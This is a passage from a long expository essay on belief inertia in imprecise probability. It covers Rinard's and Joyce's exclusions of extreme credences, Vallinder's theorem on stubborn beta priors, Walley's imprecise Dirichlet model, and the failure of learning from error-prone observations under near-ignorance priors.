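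Rinard's solution is to interpret the interval more weakly. On the usual reading, an interval from 0.00001 to 0.99999 means that no number outside it is the agent's credence, and that for every number inside it there is no fact about whether it is her credence. Rinard keeps the first claim and drops the second. The interval then rules out some numbers as Candace's credence and implies nothing about the rest. The interval from 0.000011 to 0.99998 is also accurate and slightly more specific, and there is no most specific accurate interval. Similarly, she counts a credal set as accurate if everything its members agree on is a fact about the agent. She conjectures that no formal representation of belief can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Walley's view that a model of someone's beliefs need not be exhaustive.

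Excluding the extremes works very well in Rinard's own example of failed learning, whichever reading of intervals one prefers. The urn in that example is either all green or one-tenth green, and each green marble drawn multiplies every member's odds on "all green" by 10. If the lowest starting credence is 0.00001, five green marbles bring it to 1/2 and ten to 0.99999. The choice of endpoint hardly matters, since a lowest credence of one in ten billion would reach 0.99999 after fifteen green marbles instead of ten.

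Understandably, many people first respond to belief inertia by excluding extreme credences. Bradley finds this suggestion in Joyce, Rinard, Clinton Castro and Casey Hart, and Daniel Lassiter. Excluding extreme credences works for the two-hypothesis urn because the credence functions in the set differ only in where they start. With a coin of unknown bias, they also differ in how strongly they respond to the evidence.

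### Joyce's two exclusions

Joyce described a version of the repair for the coin that excludes two kinds of member from the credal set, but he did not endorse it because it conflicts with his evidentialism.

The first kind of member rules out a whole range of biases, for example by giving zero probability to the chance of heads being between 0.45 and 0.55. Even if the coin is fair, no number of tosses can change this, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero. Joyce's first condition therefore requires every member to give positive probability to every range of chances, however narrow.

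The second kind of member assigns heads a credence close to 1 or close to 0 before any tosses. The second condition requires every member's initial credence in heads to lie between two limits, a and b, with a above 0 and b below 1. With both conditions in place, the interval was supposed to shrink as the coin was tossed, so that after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses it would be a fairly narrow band around 0.5.

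Vallinder proves that the interval need not shrink at all. His Theorem 1 concerns a set that contains every member these two conditions allow. For any record of tosses and any value t strictly between a and b, the set contains a member whose credence in heads after that record is exactly t. An agent with such a set who begins with an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 will therefore never exclude any value in it, whatever she observes.

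### The proof

Vallinder proves the theorem with beta priors, using the usual parameters α and β. The proof is shorter in terms of the mean, m = α/(α + β), and the prior strength, s = α + β, so that α = sm and β = s(1 − m).

Working backwards as before, one finds that a member of strength s finishes at t, after h heads in n tosses, if it starts from the mean

m = t + (nt − h)/s.

For a fixed record, nt − h is a fixed number, so as s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and m approaches t. Since t lies strictly between a and b, m does too once s is large enough, and the member then satisfies the second condition. It also satisfies the first, because a beta prior has positive density at every chance strictly between 0 and 1 and therefore gives every range of chances some probability.

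It also shows how strong the member has to be. If t is above the observed frequency h/n, the starting mean must be a little above t, and it stays below the upper limit b as long as

s > (nt − h)/(b − t).

If t is below the observed frequency, the condition is s > (h − nt)/(t − a).

Suppose the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Could a member still give heads a credence of 0.59? The formula requires s to be more than 90/0.01, which is 9,000. Take s = 10,000. The starting mean is then 0.59 + 90/10,000, or 0.599, just inside the upper limit. In the usual notation this is Beta(5990, 4010). After the thousand tosses its credence in heads is

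(5,990 + 500)/(10,000 + 1,000) = 6,490/11,000 = 0.59.

A thousand tosses, half of them heads, have moved it by less than a hundredth. For each credence in heads, the next table gives the strength that a member must exceed to still have that credence after a record that is half heads, if its starting mean is below 0.6.

| Credence in heads after the tosses | Strength to exceed, 1,000 tosses | Strength to exceed, 1,000,000 tosses |
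|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.59 | 9,000 | 9,000,000 |
| 0.599 | 99,000 | 99,000,000 |

A million tosses would bring the mean of Beta(5990, 4010) down to about 0.501. But a member with the same prior mean and a strength of ten million would still have a mean of 0.59. The set contains such a member because neither of Joyce's conditions limits strength.

### What survives of the interval

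If half the tosses land heads, every beta prior with a starting mean between 0.4 and 0.6 also finishes in that range, since its new mean is a weighted average of its old mean and 0.5. For the set of all such priors, the interval stays exactly where it was. If the coin is plainly biased, the interval gets wider. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the priors that respond most to evidence have means close to 0.9, while the least responsive of those that started near 0.4 have barely moved. The agent's interval now runs from 0.4 to 0.9, two and a half times its original width, despite overwhelming evidence that the coin favours heads.

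Vallinder calls this a less severe form of inertia than the original, because the values can change and spread beyond the initial interval. He is right that the observations have some effect, but the agent can never reach a more precise opinion than the one she began with, so she has not learned in the sense that the repair was meant to secure. He also draws a useful distinction between having a maximally imprecise credence and having one that evidence cannot narrow. The second condition removes the problem of maximal imprecision but still allows credences that evidence cannot narrow.

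Arbitrary endpoints are also a much bigger problem for the coin than for the urn with two hypotheses, where a different choice meant the agent had to draw a few more marbles. For the coin, the endpoints are permanent. If one person starts with limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and another with 0.3 and 0.7, they will still have those intervals after watching a million tosses of a fair coin together, and the intervals will differ only because of a choice that neither person could justify.

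MYSTERY raises the same problem as the coin. Suppose Candace treats the unknown proportion of green marbles as she would a coin's unknown chance of heads, and her set of priors consists of all the beta priors with means between 0.00001 and 0.99999. If someone draws four billion marbles from MYSTERY, with replacement, and all are green, her credence that the next will be green runs from 0.00001 to 1. The exclusions Rinard argued for are still reasonable, but they don't let Candace learn what is in the urn.

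Narrowing the initial interval further does not help either, even if it shrinks to a point. Rudolf Carnap studied a family of priors that, for a coin, are the beta priors with a mean of 1/2 and any positive strength. An agent whose credal set contains this whole family starts with a credence of exactly 1/2 in heads, so none of its members is extreme about the first toss. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, her interval runs from 0.5 to 0.9, and it is the same after 900,000 heads in a million. She would learn the coin's bias only if the coin were fair.

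Bradley concludes that people who exclude extreme means have "miss[ed] the point", and that prior strength is what causes belief inertia. Excluding extreme means is neither enough to restore learning nor necessary for it. A set of priors can include every mean between 0 and 1 and still allow learning, provided that the priors' strengths have an upper limit.

### Moderate about heads, extreme about the coin

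Beta(5990, 4010) looks moderate if one considers only the next toss, since it gives heads a credence of 0.599, which many sensible people might share. But its probability is concentrated tightly around a chance of 0.599, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. It gives the hypothesis that the chance of heads is below 0.55 a probability of less than one in a billion billion. One might become this confident after tossing a coin ten thousand times and seeing about 5,990 heads, but this coin has not been tossed.

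The exclusions still allow extreme opinions about the coin's bias, though not about the next toss. For any number above 0, some stubborn member with a mean of 0.599 assigns a lower probability to "the chance of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55". Likewise, there was no lowest starting credence in "all green" when the agent had the full range. The trimmed set therefore has the same fault as the original. The second condition doesn't remove this fault because it restricts only a member's average over the possible chances.

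Joyce's first condition comes closer, since it is about the chances themselves, but it requires only some probability above zero, however tiny. Suppose it set a fixed minimum instead, dividing the possible chances into a hundred bands of equal width and requiring every member to give each band a probability of at least, say, one in a million. This would exclude the stubborn members, because they give almost nothing to bands far from their means. The remaining members would learn together. The tosses favour chances near the observed frequency over distant ones by a factor that grows without limit, so it would eventually outweigh any member's initial odds against the band containing that frequency, which could be no more than about a million to one. After enough tosses, every member would put nearly all its probability within a band or two of the observed frequency.

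Whoever sets the minimum has to explain why it is one in a million and why there are a hundred bands. But unlike the endpoints 0.4 and 0.6, these choices mainly affect how long learning takes and how precise its result is, and they don't commit the agent in advance to any opinion about heads.

### Whether this is a problem for credal sets

One might object to Vallinder that his theorem counts against stubborn priors in general and has little to do with sets. A Bayesian with a single prior who thinks that any prior meeting Joyce's two conditions is permissible must allow people to adopt Beta(5990, 4010), or something far more stubborn, and so to change their minds as little as they like in response to any given evidence. A committed subjectivist might not mind. Anyone else will want a reason to call such priors irrational, and the defender of credal sets can use the same reason to exclude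 them from the set.

Vallinder agrees that credal sets alone do not produce inertia. It comes from combining them with the demand to include every function compatible with the evidence. He still thinks this combination is worse off than its single-prior counterpart, because it requires a person to include every stubborn prior, while the counterpart only permits them to adopt one. He goes on to argue that inertia would affect nearly all of a strict evidentialist's beliefs.

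Vallinder also doubts that anyone has yet found the shared reason, because familiar principles of rationality are either too weak or too strong. A stubborn prior can satisfy the principal principle and reflection principles, which require a person to defer to her better-informed future self. The principle of indifference would exclude stubborn priors, but also nearly all others. He leaves open that someone may formulate a principle of intermediate strength.

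The difference between permission and requirement seems real. It matters more because the theorem depends on members of every strength, not just a few oddities that a sensible agent could leave out without noticing. There is no obvious strength at which a prior becomes stubborn rather than reasonable. Ten imaginary tosses seem harmless and ten billion seem absurd, but drawing a line between them involves the same kind of vagueness that Rinard found at the ends of the interval.

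### Vallinder's suggested cure

The theorem shows only that one pair of conditions fails, and Vallinder says that others might succeed. He proposes, for example, the set of beta priors for which α lies between β/K and Kβ, where K is a fixed number. (He writes m for this number, but here m already stands for the mean.) He says that inductive learning will be possible with this set.

His own proof appears to show that the suggestion fails. The condition limits the ratio of α to β, which determines only the mean. If α/β is between 1/K and K, the mean is between 1/(K + 1) and K/(K + 1). Multiplying both parameters by a thousand leaves the ratio unchanged but makes the prior a thousand times as strong, so the proposed set contains priors of every strength.

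No value of K prevents belief inertia. With K = 1.5, the condition requires the mean to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The ratio for Beta(5990, 4010) is about 1.494, so the restricted set still contains the member that stayed at 0.59 after a thousand tosses. If half the tosses land heads, the only change is that no member now has a credence of exactly 0.4 or 0.6, though some come arbitrarily close to those values. The strictest choice, K = 1, gives Carnap's family, in which some members' credences remain arbitrarily close to 0.5 however many tosses are observed.

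This looks like a slip, but it matters little for Vallinder's purposes, because he needed only an example of a restriction that would allow learning. He could have limited the size of the parameters instead. If neither α nor β may exceed K, then s can't exceed 2K, which rules out the stubborn members.

### A test for credal sets made of beta priors

Whether a set of beta priors can learn therefore depends on whether s has an upper bound across the set, a number S that no member's strength exceeds.

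If there is, the set learns whatever the tosses are. After n tosses, the weight on a member's starting mean is s/(s + n), which is at most S/(S + n). Since the starting mean and the observed frequency both lie between 0 and 1, no member's updated mean can be further than S/(S + n) from that frequency. This limit is the same for every member and shrinks to zero as n grows, so the convergence is uniform, unlike in the set of all beta priors. After S(1 − d)/d tosses, every member's mean is within d of the observed frequency. For d = 0.01, that takes 990 tosses if S is 10 and 990,000 if S is 10,000.

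If the strengths of the set's members have no upper bound, some part of the interval is permanent. The members' means all lie between 0 and 1, so as the strengths increase without limit, infinitely many of these means must cluster around at least one value, v. Whatever the record of tosses, the strongest members near v have hardly moved, so the interval still reaches v. If the means cluster around two values, the interval can never be narrower than the distance between them. In Carnap's family they cluster only at 0.5. With Joyce's conditions or Vallinder's, they cluster around every value in the initial interval, so all of it remains.

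A set with finitely many members always passes, since one of them is the strongest. But passing is a long-run guarantee and may be of little use in practice. If the strongest member has a strength of a trillion, the formula requires about 99 trillion tosses to bring every member within 0.01 of the frequency. For anyone who expects only a few hundred observations, the size of S therefore matters as well as its existence.

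According to Bradley, Sarah Moss holds that a rule against inertia must constrain the credal set as a whole, not each member separately. He replies that a maximum strength does constrain each member separately. Both have a point, because whether some bound exists depends on the whole set, but once someone has chosen the number, anyone can check each member and discard those that exceed it. Walley made this choice part of a statistical model, the imprecise Dirichlet model.

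Any particular value of S will look arbitrary, as Rinard's endpoints did, but her weaker reading of intervals can also be applied to prior strength. Candace could say that no prior worth more than a thousand imaginary draws represents her opinion about MYSTERY, without saying where below a thousand the true limit lies or whether there is an exact one. She would still know that 99,000 draws are enough to bring every member of her set within 0.01 of the observed proportion, because a lower limit could only reduce the number needed.

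## Limiting prior strength: the imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's model for a coin is the set of all beta priors with a fixed strength s and any mean strictly between 0 and 1. He described it in his 1991 book, and Walley (1996) extended it to any number of outcomes as the imprecise Dirichlet model. The set fixes the strength but not the mean, so it includes priors that make heads almost certain and others that make tails almost certain.

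After h heads in n tosses, a member's credence in heads is (sm + h)/(s + n). Every member has the same s and the same data, so they differ only in m. As m approaches 0, the credence falls towards h/(n + s). As m approaches 1, it rises towards (h + s)/(n + s). The credence interval for heads on the next toss therefore runs from

h/(n + s) to (h + s)/(n + s).

At the lower end, all s imaginary tosses landed tails, and at the upper end they all landed heads.

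With s = 2, the interval before any tosses is 0/2 to 2/2, the whole range. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it is 7/12 to 9/12, or 0.583 to 0.75. After 500 heads in 1,000, it is 500/1,002 to 502/1,002, or 0.499 to 0.501. The woman with the coin of unknown bias can start with no opinion about the next toss and still conclude that the coin is close to fair.

Walley's model is a counterexample to a claim made by some critics of credal sets. Bradley attributes to Castro and Hart the claim that an agent who starts with 0 to 1 for heads must end with 0 to 1 whatever she observes, and reports that Moss concluded from belief inertia that rational agents should not have maximally imprecise credences. The model also removes the reason for Moss's conclusion.

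The width of the interval is s/(n + s), which depends on the number of tosses but not on how they landed. It therefore measures what Keynes called the weight of the evidence, as credal sets were supposed to do. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, compares Walley's intervals with the usual single priors for ignorance, which give heads a probability of 1/2 both before any tosses and after 100 heads in 200. With s = 2, Walley's interval is 0 to 1 before any tosses and 0.495 to 0.505 after the 200 tosses.

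### Why the general proof does not apply

The urn with two hypotheses seemed to show that an interval from 0 to 1 can't narrow gradually. That proof allowed an exception, however. The lower probability can rise above 0 if the members' likelihood ratios grow without limit as their starting credences approach 0, and in Walley's model they do. When the first toss lands heads, a member's likelihood ratio in favour of heads on the next toss is

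1 + 1/(sm).

With s = 2, a prior that assigns heads a probability of one in a million has a ratio of 500,001, and a single head raises that probability to about 1/3. The set of all beta priors also contains a prior with the same mean and a strength of a trillion. Its ratio is 1.000001, so a single head barely changes the probability.

Members that change so readily also assign a high probability to tosses landing the same way. The highest probability any of them assigns to one head and one tail in the next two tosses is 1/3 if s = 2 and 1/4 if s = 1. So an agent who chooses s = 1 has no opinion about the next toss but is at least 75 per cent confident that the next two will match. As s approaches 0, she approaches certainty, before seeing any tosses, that they will all land the same way.

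This seems to me a more serious cost than the difficulty of choosing an exact s.

 The agent learns quickly because she already expects the tosses to resemble each other, and nothing she has observed supports that expectation.

### A bag of marbles

A Dirichlet prior extends the beta prior to more than two categories. It has a strength s and a mean for each category, and the means add up to 1. Walley's example is a closed bag of marbles whose colours are unknown. Six draws produce blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. One of the six is red, so with s = 2 the interval for the probability that the next marble is red is 1/8 to 3/8.

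With a single prior, the answer depends on the list of colours. The uniform prior adds one imaginary marble for each category. If the categories are "red" and "not red", red gets 2/8, or 0.25. If they are red, blue, green and "other", it gets 2/10. With the eleven basic colour words of English, it gets 2/17, or about 0.12. Listing more colours other than red can bring the answer arbitrarily close to 0, and dividing red into enough shades can bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

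The list of colours makes no difference in Walley's model. Merging two categories of a Dirichlet prior adds their imaginary marbles together, so the total is still s. Red's share of that total can be anything from none to all of it, however finely the list divides the other colours. Bernard connects the model to a prior that Wilfred Perks proposed in 1947, which divides one imaginary observation equally among the categories. Changing the list moves that prior's answer for red between 1/7 and 2/7, which are the bounds of Walley's interval with s = 1.

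De Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015) study the general property, representation insensitivity, in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*. Predictions have this property if renaming, swapping or merging categories does not change them. They prove that a slightly modified version of Walley's model has it for every value of s. They also prove that any model with this property must start with an interval of 0 to 1 for each single outcome, so no single probability function can have it. In the box factory, if a of the first n boxes have sides of at most 1 metre, the interval for the next box is a/(n + s) to (a + s)/(n + s), whether the boxes are described by length, area or volume.

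The model also has a property called specificity. Suppose someone glimpses the seventh marble in bad light and can say only that it is red or green. The agent may then ignore the three blue marbles and use the other three draws, one red and two green. With s = 2, her interval for red becomes 1/5 to 3/5. This is wider than an interval based on all six draws, because only three of them are relevant.

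These symmetries do not guarantee learning. De Cooman and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies both of them and gives heads a lower probability of n/(n + s) if all n tosses landed heads, but 0 if even one landed tails. After 999 heads and one tail, the interval for heads under this rule is 0 to 1. Walley's model converges for a separate reason, which is that its interval always contains the observed frequency and its width shrinks to zero. (Bradley cites a theorem from the same paper for convergence, but that theorem is about the interval before any data.)

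### Choosing s

The agent learns more slowly when s is larger. Bernard describes s as the number of observations it takes to halve the width of the interval, since the width, s/(n + s), is 1 when n is 0 and 1/2 when n equals s.

| s | After 1 head in 1 toss | After 7 heads in 10 | After 500 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.636 to 0.727 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 |
| 2 | 0.333 to 1 | 0.583 to 0.75 | 0.499 to 0.501 |
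| 10 | 0.091 to 1 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.495 to 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 to 1 | 0.007 to 0.997 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

Neither extreme value of s is acceptable. As s approaches 0, one head is enough to make the agent certain of another, and if s has no upper limit, she never learns anything.

Walley suggested values of s between 1 and 2, mainly so that the interval would include the answers that established methods give. For a coin, the Jeffreys prior has a strength of 1 and the uniform prior has a strength of 2, so s = 2 covers both. With K categories, however, their strengths are K/2 and K, so no fixed s can cover them for every K. Bernard sets these priors aside because they give unreasonable results when there are many categories. That may well be right, but then one has to decide which priors the interval should cover before this argument can support a value of s.

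A better argument for s = 1 comes from classical statistics. In one of Bernard's examples, ten trials produce eight successes, and a researcher tests the hypothesis that the chance of success is at most 1/2. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of getting results at least this extreme if the chance were exactly 1/2. It depends on when the researcher planned to stop and on whether results exactly as extreme as the observed one count. The p-value ranges from 11/1,024 to 56/1,024, or about 0.011 to 0.055, so these choices can determine whether the researcher rejects the hypothesis at the usual threshold of 0.05. Walley's model with s = 1 gives the hypothesis a lower probability of 11/1,024 and an upper probability of 56/1,024, without using any information about the researcher's plans. This matters in practice, since Walley applied the model to medical trials of two treatments for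 newborn babies, where doctors had to decide when to stop.

Bernard also mentions some support for s = 2 when there are many categories, but he regards the question as unsettled and calls for a new principle to set an upper bound.

De Cooman and colleagues show that a single judgement can determine s. If φ is the agent's lower probability, after only one trial, that its outcome will occur again, then s = 1/φ − 1. So φ = 1/2 gives s = 1, and φ = 1/3 gives s = 2. They add representation insensitivity, specificity and a condition on surprise, where an agent's surprise at an outcome is her lower probability that it will not occur. Among records of the same length, each further occurrence of the outcome must reduce her surprise by at least as much as the one before. The most cautious predictions about the next outcome that satisfy all these requirements are exactly those of Walley's model. Bernard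 and others had conjectured that representation insensitivity and specificity would be enough without the condition on surprise, but the rule that collapses after a single tail is a counterexample.

Bradley thinks that s expresses an agent's attitude to epistemic risk, meaning how readily she will commit herself on limited evidence. Someone might hold that ten heads in a row should justify a credence of at least 0.8 in another. Since 10/(10 + s) must then be at least 0.8, s can't exceed 2.5. Any such minimum above 0 limits s and so restores learning. Bradley sees no need for everyone to have the same attitude, and thinks it would be too strict to call only one value of s rational. (Whether a strict evidentialist can allow attitudes like these to shape her beliefs is a further question.)

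Disagreements about s at least matter less as evidence accumulates. After a million tosses, the intervals of two people who chose s = 2 and s = 10 differ by less than 0.00001 at either end.

A larger s does not always make Walley's original model more cautious. After one head and one tail, the lower probability that the next two tosses will differ is 0.338 with s = 0.1 but 0.343 with s = 0.5. De Cooman and colleagues avoid this by also including priors of every strength below s, since adding priors can never make an interval narrower. Their version gives the same intervals for the next outcome as Walley's.

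### What the model assumes

The formula uses only the number of heads and the number of tosses, which is appropriate if the tosses are exchangeable. Suppose that a thousand tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. With s = 2, the interval for heads on the next toss is 0.499 to 0.501, although almost anyone would by then expect the pattern to continue. An agent who wants to discover such patterns needs a different set of priors. Statisticians have developed weaker forms of exchangeability, and Bradley notes that some of these have counterparts for credal sets. But Bradley also acknowledges, in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, that many inference problems lack the structure the model needs. If a question does not belong to any series of similar cases, there are no values of h and n to put into the formula.

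The agent must also be able to tell which observations belong to the same category, though she doesn't need a complete list of categories in advance. After the six marbles, her intervals for purple and for "some colour not yet drawn" are both 0 to 1/4. Neither would change if all six marbles had been blue, or if they had been six different colours. Six different colours in six draws are surely a reason to expect more new ones, but the model can't reflect this because it uses only how often the category in question has occurred. In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin offer an alternative that makes no assumption about the number of possible categories.

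Universal generalisations are a harder problem. Suppose a coin has landed heads on all n tosses so far, and let s = 1. The lower probability that the next N tosses will all land heads is n/(n + N), and the upper probability is 1. After 1,000 heads, the interval is 0.999 to 1 for heads on the next toss, 0.5 to 1 for heads on all of the next thousand, and 0.001 to 1 for heads on all of the next million. So however long the record of heads, the agent has almost no opinion about whether some longer run of future tosses will all land heads.

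Each prior in Walley's set gives probability 0 to the claim that the coin will land heads on all of infinitely many future tosses, and no number of observed heads can change that. This is because a beta prior spreads its probability over the possible chances and leaves none for a chance of exactly 1. The limitation comes from the priors in the set, and symmetry does not make it inevitable. Bradley mentions work by Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská in which an agent who satisfies various symmetry conditions can become more confident of a generalisation by observing instances of it.

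Some ordinary statistical questions lead to similar trouble. A sample large enough to give a narrow interval for the next outcome may still give a very wide one for other questions about the same data. In one of Bernard's examples, an outcome has not occurred in 100 trials. With s = 1, the probability that it occurs on the next trial runs from 0 to 1/101, but the probability that its chance is above 0.001 runs from 0 to 0.905. In another example, 115 people are classified by two traits. Four have only the first trait, four have only the second, 107 have neither and nobody has both. The probability that the traits tend to occur together runs from 0 to 0.866 with s = 1, and from 0 to 0.986 with s = 2. (Bernard's slides attach the figures in both examples to the opposite hypotheses, but the model gives them for the ones stated here.) The wide intervals are reasonable in both examples, because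 the data fit either hypothesis well.

### Numerical data

Walley's approach also works for averages. Suppose that scores on a test must lie between a lowest value y₁ and a highest value y₂, and that n scores have a mean of ȳ. Bernard's interval for the population mean runs from

(nȳ + s·y₁)/(n + s) to (nȳ + s·y₂)/(n + s).

The imaginary observations are now either s scores at the bottom of the scale or s scores at the top. If 98 scores on a scale from 0 to 100 have a mean of 40, then with s = 2 the interval is 39.2 to 41.2. Before the agent saw any scores, it was 0 to 100. The interval depends heavily on the limits of the scale. If the same 98 scores came from a scale that went up to a million, the upper end would be about 20,039. If the scale had no upper limit, the interval would have no upper limit either, however many observations the agent had.

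*Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) extends near-ignorance to data that need not fall into a finite list of categories, using Dirichlet processes, which are priors over entire distributions. Before any data are observed, the expected value of any bounded quantity that depends on the next observation can lie anywhere in that quantity's range. Data then narrow the range of expected values. The paper uses this approach to test whether one variable tends to be smaller than another, without assuming that either follows a bell curve. De Cooman and colleagues suggest investigating two other families of priors, one proposed by Walley in 1997 and one by Francesca Mangili and Alessio Benavoli in 2013. Research on the original problem also continues, and *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) lists Walley's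 model among the alternatives to standard Bayesian methods for categorical data.

All the intervals so far also depend on the agent recording every observation correctly. *Learning Under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, 2006) shows that if there is any chance, however small, of mistaking each outcome for every other, the interval for the next outcome is again [0, 1].

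## Learning when observations may be wrong

Suppose that the agent does not see the coin herself. A camera reads each toss and gets it wrong with probability ε, independently of its other mistakes. She knows ε, which is well below 1/2. If the coin's chance of heads is x, the chance that the camera reports heads is

ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

With ε = 0.01, this runs from 0.01 for a coin that never lands heads to 0.99 for one that always does.

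Someone with a single prior can usually ignore such a small error rate. After 100 reported heads, the uniform prior gives a credence of 0.990 to heads on the next toss, whether or not the calculation allows for misreadings. With Walley's set of priors, the credence interval after the same reports is 0.980 to 1 if s = 2 and the camera is perfect, but 0 to 1 if the camera misreads one toss in a hundred, or even one in a billion.

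Walley's set learns from perfect readings because the members that start furthest from the data also move furthest. When a head is only a report, a member that gives heads a probability of one in a million has room for a different explanation, which is that the coin landed tails and the camera misread it. The likelihood ratio that one reported head provides in favour of heads on the next toss is

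1 + (1 − 2ε) / (ε(s + 1) + (1 − 2ε)sm).

If ε is 0, this equals the earlier 1 + 1/(sm), which grows without limit as m approaches 0. With ε = 0.01 and s = 2, it never exceeds 33.7. One reported head therefore raises the member's credence from one in a million to only about 1 in 30,000, whereas a perfect reading raised it to about 1/3. The member soon catches up, because several misreadings in a row are very improbable. Its credence is 0.002 after two reported heads, 0.085 after three and 0.60 after four.

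Members that start much lower have not caught up even after 100 reported heads. The table gives their credences in heads on the next toss, with s = 2.

| Starting credence in heads | After 100 heads, perfect camera | After 100 reported heads, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 1 in a million | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 10^−194 | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| 10^−196 | 0.980 | 0.417 |
| 10^−198 | 0.980 | 0.007 |
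| 10^−200 | 0.980 | 0.00007 |

The probability of 100 misreadings in a row is 0.01^100, or 10^−200, but a member can give heads a probability so much smaller that 100 misreadings remain the more likely explanation.

More reports don't help. However the coin landed, the probability of any particular record of n reports lies between ε^n and (1 − ε)^n. The likelihood ratio for any hypothesis about the tosses is therefore at most ((1 − ε)/ε)^n, which for 100 reports is 99^100, or about 4 × 10^199. Because this limit is the same for every member, the lower probability stays at 0, as it did with Rinard's urn.

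### The theorem

The effect first appeared in computer simulations in July 2004, and it is easy to miss. In one example from Piatti's thesis, the observations have an error rate of 0.2 and consist of 12 reported heads and 23 reported tails. A graph of the members' updated credences in heads against their starting credences seems to reach no higher than about 0.34. Only an enlargement of the stretch between 0.99999 and 1 shows the curve rising to 1.

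Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani proved the result for Walley's model in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (2005). In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009), Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues extended it to every near-ignorance prior. In their general setting, nobody can directly observe the true outcome, called the latent variable, but a reading, called the manifest variable, gives information about it. The agent knows how probable each reading is given each true outcome, and the readings depend on the unknown chances only through those outcomes.

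Let f be any continuous function of the chances, such as the chance of heads itself. Let L be the probability of the readings she received, as a function of the chances. Suppose that L is continuous and greater than 0 for all possible chances, and that the members' expected values of f initially cover the whole range from its minimum to its maximum. Then, by the theorem, the expected values still cover that range after she updates on the readings.

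The proof resembles the one for the urn. Since the expected values of f reach up to its maximum, some members have all but a tiny fraction δ of their weight on chances where f is close to that maximum. L is at least some positive number c near those chances and at most 1 elsewhere, so updating multiplies a member's odds on the other chances by at most 1/c. Since δ can be arbitrarily small while c stays the same, some members still have nearly all their weight near the maximum after updating. The same argument works for the minimum.

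The theorem does not apply to Walley's model when the readings are perfect, because L is then x^h(1 − x)^(n − h). A single head makes L 0 at x = 0, and a single tail makes it 0 at x = 1. After only heads, L is still positive at x = 1, so the upper probability of heads remains 1.

Piatti and colleagues illustrate the result with a medical test. An agent wants to know how common a disease is, and she knows exactly how often the test misses it and how often it gives a false alarm. If both errors are possible, then under a near-ignorance prior her credence that the next person is ill ranges from 0 to 1 no matter how many people she tests. The same is true for continuous readings, such as a blood measurement whose errors follow a bell curve. For Walley's model, the thesis shows that the result holds even if the error rate varies between readings, or if the agent has only a continuous probability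 distribution over the error rates.

Partial learning is possible if one kind of mistake never happens. Piatti and colleagues prove that, in Walley's model, the lower probability of an outcome rises above 0 exactly when the agent receives a reading that only that outcome could have produced. The upper probability falls below 1 exactly when she receives a reading that the outcome could not have produced. Suppose a test for a disease never gives a false alarm but sometimes misses the disease, and 10 of 100 people test positive. With s = 2, the lower probability that the next person is ill is at least 10/102, or 0.098. The upper probability is still 1, because every negative result could be a miss.

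### Predicting the reports instead

Predicting the camera's reports instead of the coin doesn't help an agent who takes account of how the camera produces them. With ε = 0.01, the chance of a reported head must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, so her credence in a reported head starts out spanning that range and never narrows.

She could instead apply Walley's formula directly to the reports, as if the chance of a reported head could be anything from 0 to 1, and then correct for the error rate. After 100 reported heads, this gives an interval for the chance of heads of 0.990 to 1.010. In a worse example from the thesis, with an error rate of 0.2 and no heads in ten reports, the interval runs from −0.33 to −0.06.

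Most people who use Walley's model treat the reports as the actual outcomes. Piatti and colleagues consider this hard to justify, since it assumes perfect observation, but they acknowledge that it has given useful results in practice. They describe the conflict between their theorem and this success as an open problem.

In the table, the two calculations agree for every member of the credal set that does not start with an absurdly extreme credence. This suggests that someone who ignores the error rate gets roughly the interval she would get by allowing for errors and leaving out the absurd members. She is unintentionally using a smaller credal set than the one she says represents her ignorance.

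### Restrictions that restore learning

According to the theorem, learning is possible only if the readings can rule something out or the prior is not near-ignorant about the quantity in question. Since few instruments are perfect, Piatti and colleagues take their result as strong evidence against using near-ignorance priors in real statistical problems. They recommend looking for states of belief that are very weak but stronger than near-ignorance.

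When misreadings are possible, a set of beta priors therefore needs means that stay away from 0 and 1, as well as the limit on prior strength that was enough for learning from perfect readings. The restriction on means can be extremely mild. If s = 2 and every prior mean is between one in a million and 999,999 in a million, the interval after the 100 reported heads is 0.980 to 1, as it was with a perfect camera. A cut-off at 10^−60 gives the same result to three decimal places.

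Limits on the means and an upper limit on strength are still not enough, because very weak priors can also prevent learning. A beta prior with a strength close to 0 puts nearly all its weight on chances next to 0 and 1. Suppose the camera reports 50 heads and 50 tails. A coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails explain this record equally well, since each requires 50 misreadings. A prior with a mean of 0.6 and a strength of 10^−80 therefore still gives heads a probability of 0.6. Nearly all its weight remains on the coin always landing the same way and half the reports being mistakes. Anyone who starts with every strength below 2, as the cautious version of Walley's model does, also has to exclude these very weak priors.

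These members put too little weight on the chances in between. The minimum considered earlier for stubborn priors corrects this, so it works for misread tosses too. It requires every member to give each of a hundred bands of chances a probability of at least one in a million. But no member can then give heads a probability below about 0.00005, so the agent no longer starts with the full range.

Piatti and colleagues suggest a similar requirement, that every member be at least some fixed distance from the priors that are certain of one outcome. Preliminary experiments showed that this allows learning. They think the main difficulty is justifying the distance, and hope that someone will find principles of weak belief from which it follows.

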